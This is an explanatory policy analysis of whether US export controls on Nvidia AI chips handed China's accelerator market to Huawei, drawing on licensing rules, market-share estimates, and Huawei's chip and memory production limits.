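# Does denying Nvidia chips to China hand the market to Huawei?

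## The claim, and the chips and companies involved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips American companies may sell to China. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the world market for these chips. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend line. After four years of changing rules, people in Washington still disagree over whether the restrictions hold back China's AI industry or mainly give Huawei a market that Nvidia used to dominate.

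Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made the bluntest case for selling chips to China. In October 2025, he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*). He repeated the zero figure in spring 2026 in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a bipartisan policy group, and said that the policy of denying chips to China "has already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). By late May, he was telling CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and he blamed the export controls (eWeek, 2026, *Jensen Huang*).

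Huang's figure of zero refers to Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It also stopped being true for a while, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

Supporters of denial have two replies. One is that Huawei is short of chips. If it already sells every Ascend chip it can make, a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia mostly goes without. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, is among those who see signs that the controls are working. He discussed Huawei's prospects against Nvidia in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The other reply is that Beijing would favour Huawei whatever Washington did. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher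 cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Huang looks at market share, while supporters of denial mostly care about how much computing power Chinese AI developers end up with. A policy can give Huawei more of the market and still limit that computing power.

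### What an AI chip consists of

A finished AI chip has three main parts, made by different companies. One is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Nvidia and Huawei both design their own dies and pay a contract manufacturer to produce them. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 dispute, is made by TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). American rules have barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020, so it depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Some dies always come out faulty, and the yield is the share that work.

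High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the logic die and is wired to deliver data very fast. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and Micron of the United States is third. China's main hope for a domestic source is CXMT, its largest maker of memory chips.

A rough calculation shows why memory matters. An H200 can read about 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its HBM. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to pass all 70 billion bytes through the processor to produce each word fragment of an answer for a single user. That limits the chip to about 69 fragments a second, however fast its logic die is. A chip with a good logic die and poor memory therefore spends much of its time waiting for data. Operators partly get around this by serving many users at once, so that each read of the memory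 can be used for all of them.

A packaging plant joins the logic die and the HBM stacks by setting them side by side on a base with very fine wiring, because an ordinary circuit board could not carry data between them quickly enough. One package may hold more than one logic die. Huawei's 910C, its main model of 2025, holds two, so a million dies from SMIC would make at most half a million 910Cs. Faulty dies and failed packages would reduce that number, as would any shortage of HBM.

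Buyers use the chips for training and inference. Training is building a model from data, and for the largest models it takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks. Inference is running a trained model to generate responses, reasoning and actions, as Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes it. The two jobs place different demands on a chip. When Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip meant to satisfy American rules, it cut the arithmetic speed to roughly a seventh of that of the H100, its main data-centre chip of 2023, but kept the memory fast. This made the H20 poor for training but quite good for inference, so a single ranking of chips by "power" is misleading.

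CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and it includes a large stock of ready-made routines that other AI software relies on. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN. Code written directly for CUDA must be reworked to run on an Ascend chip. Huang regards CUDA's breadth and the number of people who use it as Nvidia's real protection against rivals, and he thinks American policy risks conceding developers and technical standards to China. Both views come from *Jensen Huang*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

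### What Washington allowed, and when

"Denial" suggests one steady policy. In fact the limit has moved several times, in both directions.

- October 2022: the first controls took effect. Since that year Washington has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China, as Fortune (2025) recalls. A tightening in 2023 led Nvidia to design the H20.
- 9 April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.
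- August 2025: Washington reversed course and licensed some H20 sales. They brought in about $60 million, where the H20 had earned $4.6 billion in the quarter of the April order.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China, and its American rival AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.
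- 15 January 2026: a new rule replaced the presumption that Washington would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review.
- By May 2026: the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 chips.
- 16 November 2026: the department filed a rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. It took effect three days later.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China.

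The January rule set its ceiling using two measures. A chip's total processing performance had to be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth had to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's is about 15,800, based on its published specifications. The MI325X is only just under the ceiling.

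The export conditions were demanding on paper. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American users. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan passed through the United States before going to China, and the government collected its 25% as an import tariff when they arrived. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. Under that cap, exporters could ship all 879,868 licensed chips only if American customers had received at least 1.76 million of the same models.

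Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave a reason similar to Huang's. He said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Reports on the licences give two totals, 879,868 and 272,000 chips, because they count different groups of buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) rounds the larger total to "more than 879,000" and compares it with requests for 3.4 million. The smaller total covers only Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These four attracted attention because all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged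 military-backed companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports, though three were not on the list when the Commerce Department issued the licences.

So the 272,000 chips are part of the 879,868, and about 608,000 were approved for other buyers. Tencent's share was 150,000. Alibaba asked for 950,000 and was approved for 75,000, and that shortfall of 875,000 is about a third of all the chips that companies requested and Washington did not approve. Both totals include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so neither counts only H200s.

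Neither measures deliveries. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the August-to-October quarter would amount to 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, about a ninth of the licensed number. Those sales made up 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. By then, Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports limited sales more than Washington's rules did.

A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent one abroad, in Malaysia for example, and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced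 IC* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

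The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. It also makes it harder for some chip designers to show that their products fall outside the controls, and it repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced. The rule requires a licence to serve Chinese customers from abroad, though some news reports describe it as a ban, and its strictness will depend on how many licences Washington grants. Morrison Foerster lists no change that withdraws the January policy on selling H200s into China itself.

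That makes Nvidia's announcement the next day harder to interpret. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Pressure from Washington, Beijing's refusal to let the chips in, or a change of course under new management would each explain it. The end of H200 sales is therefore evidence of what American denial does only if that denial caused it.

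### Four statements inside the claim

The claim that "denial hands the market to Huawei" combines several assertions, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all. The table lists each assertion with the steps of the inquiry that bear on it.

| Statement | What would count against it | Steps that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei took the sales Nvidia lost | Other Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips or rented chips filled the gap, or nothing did | Measuring who supplies China's AI chips; converting chip counts into computing power |
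| Huawei could take them because it had chips to sell | Huawei's output fell far short of demand | Estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei can make; converting chip counts into computing power |
| Huawei would not have taken them without the denial | Beijing would have steered buyers to Huawei anyway, or Huawei would have sold its whole output either way | Reading what Chinese companies buy when they can choose; judging the cost of moving to Huawei's software; establishing what Beijing lets companies buy; working out whether a denied Nvidia chip becomes a Huawei sale |
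| The result weakens American influence | Chinese companies would have used Nvidia's chips only until they could leave, or their use of them gave Washington no hold | Testing whether sales keep China dependent on American technology; judging the cost of moving to Huawei's software |

Market share is the evidence people quote most, but it is a poor guide to whether the third statement is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power. Nvidia sells them 60, and Huawei sells them 40, which is all it can make. If Washington then blocks Nvidia, Huawei's share rises from 40% to 100%, but it still sells only 40 units, and Chinese companies are left 60 short. If Huawei had instead had another 60 units sitting unsold in a warehouse, its share would also have risen to 100%, but Chinese companies would still have got all 100 units.

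Supporters of sales reasonably reply that the example stops too soon. Without foreign competitors, Huawei can count on orders and pay for new production lines, and its customers have to learn CANN. The 40 units may become 80 in a few years, partly because of Washington's policy. How much the policy contributes depends on what limits Huawei's output. Denial helps Huawei expand if it lacks money or customers, but if it lacks machinery and memory that it cannot buy at any price, the extra orders mostly add to its backlog.

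The fourth statement could be true or false regardless of the others. Denying China the chips might reduce American influence even if Huawei gained hardly any sales, provided that enough Chinese developers stopped writing software for Nvidia's chips. If selling chips never gave Washington much influence, Huawei might take every sale Nvidia lost without reducing it.

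## Measuring who supplies China's AI chips

Jensen Huang and IDC, an American market-research firm, counted different chips when estimating Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Huang put it at zero in October 2025, while IDC put it at 55% for all of 2025 and 34% for the first half of 2026.

Counting units is the simplest way to measure each supplier's share, but it gives a small workstation card the same weight as a chip built for a training cluster. Measuring revenue gives more weight to expensive chips. Measuring computing power gives more weight to fast ones, but requires converting every model into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's rated computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Shares can also differ by use. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed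 half the market while Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

Nvidia's share also depends on whether the count covers new sales or all the chips in use. By IDC's figures, suppliers shipped about 6 million AI chips in China between January 2025 and June 2026. Nvidia supplied roughly 2.9 million of them, or 48%, and Huawei 1.4 million, or 23%. In the latest half-year alone, Nvidia's share was 34%. Including chips from 2024 and earlier, when Nvidia dominated, would raise its share above 48%. A count of chips on the mainland also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

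### IDC's figures for 2025 and early 2026

Reuters saw both IDC reports, and most of the published figures come from its articles. IDC counted 2.008 million data-centre AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the supplier figures for that half-year. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives most of the 2025 supplier figures, and SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence* gives Hygon's. Where IDC's published figure is a percentage, the table converts it to units and marks the result "about".

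| Supplier | Units, all of 2025 | Units, first half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others, including AMD | about 410,000 | about 377,000 | 19% |
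| Total | 4 million | 2.008 million | 100% |

Nvidia's shipments were down 44% from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier.

Chinese suppliers together had about 64% of the market, according to 中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎 全球存算一体前五厂商占近七成份额* (2026). The five Chinese companies in the table account for 47 percentage points of that, which leaves about 17% for smaller Chinese firms, more than T-Head, Cambricon and Kunlunxin had combined. Huawei's share of all Chinese-made units fell from 49% in 2025 to about 45% in the first half of 2026. If Nvidia's market went to anyone, it therefore went to a group of companies of which Huawei is the largest.

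The figures are somewhat imprecise, so differences of a few percentage points between suppliers deserve little weight. 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made about 95% of non-GPU accelerators, a category that includes Huawei's Ascend chips but excludes processors descended from graphics chips, such as Nvidia's. The four companies' share is 88% in the unit figures above, and rounding explains only part of the difference.

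### Which Nvidia chips make up the 34%

IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the B200 and B300, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Both are newer, much faster chips that exceed Washington's ceiling for sales to China.

Licensed H200s can account for at most a tenth of the 678,000 Nvidia units in IDC's count. Nvidia had started sending small batches to China by the quarter that ended in late July, and they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. Even if that quarter's data-centre revenue was as high as the next quarter's $107.6 billion, 1% of it would buy only about 43,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, and some of those would have arrived after June.

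The most likely candidates are cards weak enough to stay within the American limits, such as those in Nvidia's RTX Pro workstation line. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Chinese companies get Nvidia computing power either by buying compliant cards or by renting it abroad. Compliant cards are cheaper than an H200, so a large number would add fairly little to Nvidia's revenue.

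Old stock may account for some of the rest. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters article, describes IDC's 2025 figures as covering the market for accelerator servers. If IDC counts a chip when a server containing it ships, a chip that Nvidia sold in early 2025 could appear in the figures months later. Smuggled chips are a third possibility. If IDC counts them, Nvidia could have a share in China even with no direct sales of B300s there.

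A similar gap existed when Huang first claimed zero. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from IDC's annual figure leaves about a million Nvidia units for the second half, yet the $60 million of licensed H20 sales would buy only 6,000 chips at $10,000 each. Huang's zero is roughly right for the powerful data-centre chips that Nvidia sells directly, but not for all Nvidia hardware. The 34% reflects how many Nvidia units reached China, but without a breakdown by product it is a poor guide to their computing power.

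### Why other estimates disagree

Bernstein, a brokerage and research firm, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each held about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025. It expected Nvidia's share to fall to around 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report from June. IDC puts the 2025 shares at 55% for Nvidia and 20% for Huawei.

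If Bernstein measured revenue, that would explain part of the gap. Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many units as Huawei in 2025 by IDC's count, so for their revenue to be equal, the average Huawei chip would have to cost 2.7 times as much as the average Nvidia one. That is quite possible if many of the Nvidia units were small cards.

The 8% forecast also looks more accurate when share is measured by revenue rather than units. Between late April and late October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were at most about $3.5 billion, with less than $1.1 billion in the earlier quarter and $2.4 billion in the later one. 中金在线 cites a forecast of 447.4 billion yuan for the whole Chinese AI chip market in 2026, or about $64 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Huang has valued the market at $50 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales are between 5% and 7% of those totals. Adding the compliant cards would raise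 the share, but nobody has published their value.

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, measures the market by AI servers. It put the combined share of all foreign suppliers at 34% in 2025 and forecast 21% for 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). IDC put Nvidia and AMD together at 59% in 2025. For 2026, TrendForce forecast 56% for Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon and a separate 23% for chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, which makes the total Chinese share 79%.

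Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. He conceded that reliable market data are hard to collect and relied on information that Huawei had received. IDC's count for the first half of the year put Nvidia ahead by 106,000 units. Xu could be right about revenue, computing power or the months after June, but he has not published figures that would let anyone check. Both he and Huang have reasons to put Nvidia's share low. A low figure makes Huawei look like the winner to customers and helps Huang argue that the controls have failed.

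### Common mistakes with these figures

Four mistakes turn up often enough in this debate to be worth checking for.

- Confusing Nvidia's guidance with its shipments. Huang explained in October 2025 that Nvidia's financial forecasts assumed no sales in China and that any sales there would be a bonus, as Ma reported. Leaving China out of a forecast protects investors from disappointment. It does not mean that nothing shipped, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter a year later shows how far the two can diverge. Nvidia's quarters also end in late January, April, July and October, so they do not line up with IDC's half-years.
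- Treating a forecast as a result. 3dtested, a hardware website, dates Bernstein's 8% to "this year" in one passage and to "the coming years" in another. IDC's count cannot produce 8% for 2026 at all. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, the market would have to total about 8.5 million units for the year, which means 6.5 million in the second half alone, more than three times the first half.
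- Counting small inference cards as equal to large chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* covers only high-end chips for cloud data centres. It forecasts 2.123 million from Chinese vendors in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year. Definitions may differ in other ways too, but on these numbers nearly half of the Chinese cards in IDC's count were not high-end.
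- Leaving out smuggled or rented chips. Counting only recorded shipments to the mainland makes Huawei's share of the computing power available to Chinese companies look larger than it is.

### Where Nvidia's lost sales went

Suppliers shipped about 1.9 million accelerators in the first half of 2025, calculated from the shipments and growth rates that 中金在线 gives for the first half of 2026. GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, from about 1.34 million a year earlier. Shipments of other accelerators rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million, from about 565,000.

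Nvidia shipped 678,000 units, 56% of its total a year earlier, which implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. For Huawei, the comparison assumes that "just over 300,000" means 307,000.

| Group | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,211,000 | 678,000 | −533,000 |
| Huawei | 307,000 | 572,000 | +265,000 |
| Other GPUs, Chinese and AMD | 128,000 | 313,000 | +185,000 |
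| Other accelerators that are not GPUs | 257,000 | 444,000 | +187,000 |
| Total | 1,903,000 | 2,007,000 | +104,000 |

Rounding in the published percentages could move the two "other" rows by about 20,000 units each way.

Huawei's gain was half the size of Nvidia's loss. The other suppliers combined gained about 372,000 units, more than Huawei did. In total, Nvidia's rivals, including Huawei, added 637,000 units, which offset Nvidia's loss and accounted for the market's growth of about 5%.

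No one can match each unsold Nvidia chip to a Huawei chip that sold, but the figures suggest an upper limit. If Huawei would have at least kept its 2025 volume with Nvidia in the market, then at most 265,000 of its sales came from Nvidia's retreat, equal to half the units Nvidia lost. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 265,000, because some of Huawei's new customers may have been adding capacity they would have bought anyway. 虎嗅网 similarly describes Chinese chipmakers as receiving both new demand and orders that replaced Nvidia's.

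The annual total for 2025 also makes it possible to compare the second half of that year with the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell by roughly 310,000 units, from about 990,000, while Huawei's rose by only about 67,000, from 505,000. Other suppliers gained some 150,000, and the whole market shrank by about 90,000. Most of Huawei's year-on-year growth had therefore happened by the end of 2025, and its gain since then equalled only about a fifth of Nvidia's loss. Supporters of denial can reasonably argue that Chinese suppliers did not fill the gap. But the totals are rounded, and because Huawei introduced a new generation of Ascend chips in 2026, the computing power it shipped may have grown more than the number of units.

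### Why this does not yet show that denial caused the shift

News reports on the same IDC figures explain Nvidia's fall differently. 凤凰网 attributes it to American export controls and the expansion of Nvidia's Chinese rivals. 劉 (2026), in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, also following Reuters, adds that Beijing promotes domestic chips and makes companies get approval before they import Nvidia chips that comply with American rules. Shipment data cannot show whether Washington or Beijing blocked a sale, since the chips go uncounted either way.

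The starting point of the comparison makes this harder, because the first half of 2025 includes the last unrestricted sales of the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter of the April order, or about 380,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 each. Losing those sales could therefore account for around 70% of Nvidia's decline of 533,000 units.

However, Ma recounts that after Washington resumed licensing the H20, Chinese regulators reportedly told technology companies not to buy it. At least for the H20, Beijing's opposition explains the missing sales in the first half of 2026 better than US restrictions do.

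Supporters of sales can reasonably reply that American denial came first and provoked the policy that now keeps Nvidia out. ServerNews reports that the ban on the H20 alarmed Beijing, and that officials began pushing companies toward domestic chips while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell the H200. The order of events fits this account, but it does not show that Beijing would otherwise have left the market open. SemiWiki, reposting Reuters, describes a wave of government spending on computing centres in 2025, with many projects carrying an implicit instruction to buy Chinese. Beijing also had reasons unrelated to the H20 for building up a chip industry.

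Some of the change may have little to do with either government. Companies are using AI models more, which increases the need for inference, and Chinese internet firms are designing chips for their own inference work. These firms might have moved some of that work off Nvidia's GPUs anyway. The near-80% rise in non-GPU accelerators also fits this explanation.

Huawei's Xu has said that the company supplies as many chips as it can produce and still cannot meet Chinese demand. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, likewise told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply. If they are right, Huawei's shipments rose from 307,000 to 572,000 because it made more chips. Nvidia's absence explains that increase only if that absence helped Huawei expand production.

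## Estimating how many Ascend chips Huawei can make

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 run from at most 200,000 to just over 800,000, and the spread comes mostly from what each analyst chose to count. The usual method starts with wafers, the silicon discs 300 millimetres across on which a factory prints many dies at once, and calculates two limits:

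- Chips that the logic dies allow = wafers started × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield
- Chips that the memory allows = memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Huawei's output cannot exceed the smaller of the two. Packaging yield appears in both lines because a failed package usually wastes its memory as well as its dies.

### From wafer to finished chip

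Die yield is the most uncertain number in the first line. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that one defect ruins a die. If a die has area A and the factory leaves D defects per square centimetre, the die carries A × D defects on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Large dies suffer badly under this formula. If a die yields 50%, a die of twice the area yields 25%.

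Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that each of the 910C's two logic dies measures about 665 square millimetres and each of the 950's two about 400. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work (exp(−1.33)), as would 45% of the smaller ones (exp(−0.8)). A wafer fits roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, so it would give about 21 working 910C dies, enough for 10 chips, or 64 working 950 dies, enough for 32, before packaging losses. Cutting the die's area by 40% therefore roughly triples the number of chips per wafer. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the redesign.

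The result depends heavily on the defect density:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 665 mm² die | 910Cs per wafer | Yield of a 400 mm² die | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 20.6 | 67% | 47.9 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 10.6 | 45% | 32.1 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 5.4 | 30% | 21.5 |
| 0.4 | 7% | 2.8 | 20% | 14.4 |

There is little published evidence on SMIC's yields. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the yield of the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon. If those dies measure between 600 and 800 square millimetres, the defect density is between 0.20 and 0.27 per square centimetre. In an example from Epoch AI, an assumed yield of 70% for Huawei's 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020 phone chip implies a density of 0.26, and a yield of only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. It is therefore reasonable to assume a density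 of 0.2, though this is perhaps a little generous to SMIC.

The formula itself probably errs the other way, by underestimating how many dies are usable. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than random scatter would, and a designer can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (September 2025) cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who said only that yields were underwhelming, though Huawei had improved its output over the summer.

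### SMIC's wafers and its eight-month cycle

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's advanced capacity (for chips of the 7-nanometre class or better) at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call a conservative estimate. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* that SMIC wants to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting point of 20,000.

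Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre and a packaging yield of 80%, the rate Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascend chips, those would take about 92,000 wafers, or 7,700 a month. That is about a sixth of the larger estimate of SMIC's capacity, 45,000 wafers a month. With 0.4 defects, Huawei would need nearly 24,000 wafers a month, which is about half of the larger estimate but more than all of the smaller one, 20,000. Logic dies are therefore the tighter limit only if SMIC's yields and capacity are both near the low end of the published range, or if other customers take most of the wafers.

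We can use the same arithmetic to check other people's claims. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if all of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascend dies and memory were plentiful. At 0.2 defects, that would take about 49,000 wafers a month, which falls well between their capacity figures for 2025 and 2026. Their statement that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month cannot be right for the 910C, because even two million would require 100 good dies per wafer, and a wafer holds only about 80. They presumably meant a longer period.

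SMIC's other customers also want those wafers. Phone chips and Cambricon's processors are made on the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of this capacity as the more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia, ahead of any weakness in Chinese chip design. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In November, it said the AI chip supply chain would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, Reuters).

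These company-wide figures are weaker evidence about Ascend than they look, because SMIC earns much of its money from older and simpler chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports how SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, explained the record $3.19 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The AI-related products he mentioned were power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go around an AI processor. The AI boom can therefore keep SMIC busy, but we can't infer from that how many Ascend dies it makes.

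JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of its wafer at SMIC to finished packaging, compared with roughly three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, and a production line that opened in the summer of 2026 adds to Huawei's output in 2027. Multiplying the 2026 figure of 60,000 wafers a month by twelve would overstate 2026 production.

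Huawei is also equipping factories of its own. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plants they believe Huawei owns could together exceed SMIC's output by 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, that could pass SMIC's comparable lines once fully running. No one has published wafer counts for these plants to check those expectations against. The plants are the main reason to think that the logic limit might be looser than it appears from SMIC's numbers.

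### The dies and memory that Huawei bought abroad

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues calculate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI puts the price of the wafers at roughly $500 million and says Huawei bought them through an intermediary. The two figures are compatible if we assume a price of $10,000 a wafer. Huawei would then have bought 50,000 wafers and got 58 dies from each, a yield of about 72%. SMIC would get 21 dies from the same wafer at 0.2 defects per square centimetre.

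That stock could have covered nearly everything Huawei shipped in those two years. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, which use one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. SMIC made some of them, so part of the TSMC stock lasted into 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by about June of that year. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore poor evidence of how many chips Chinese factories could make unaided.

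Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM in much the same way. On 2 December 2024, the US announced new HBM controls, with full compliance required by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and the total from all suppliers reached 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks for its 128 gigabytes of memory, so 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

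### Why memory is the tighter limit

Without those imported stacks, Huawei needs memory from Chinese factories, which make very little of it. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 chips, and they gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The available logic dies would have been enough for over 5 million. They also noted that in trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on a wafer. China would presumably have asked for those if it were short of logic dies.

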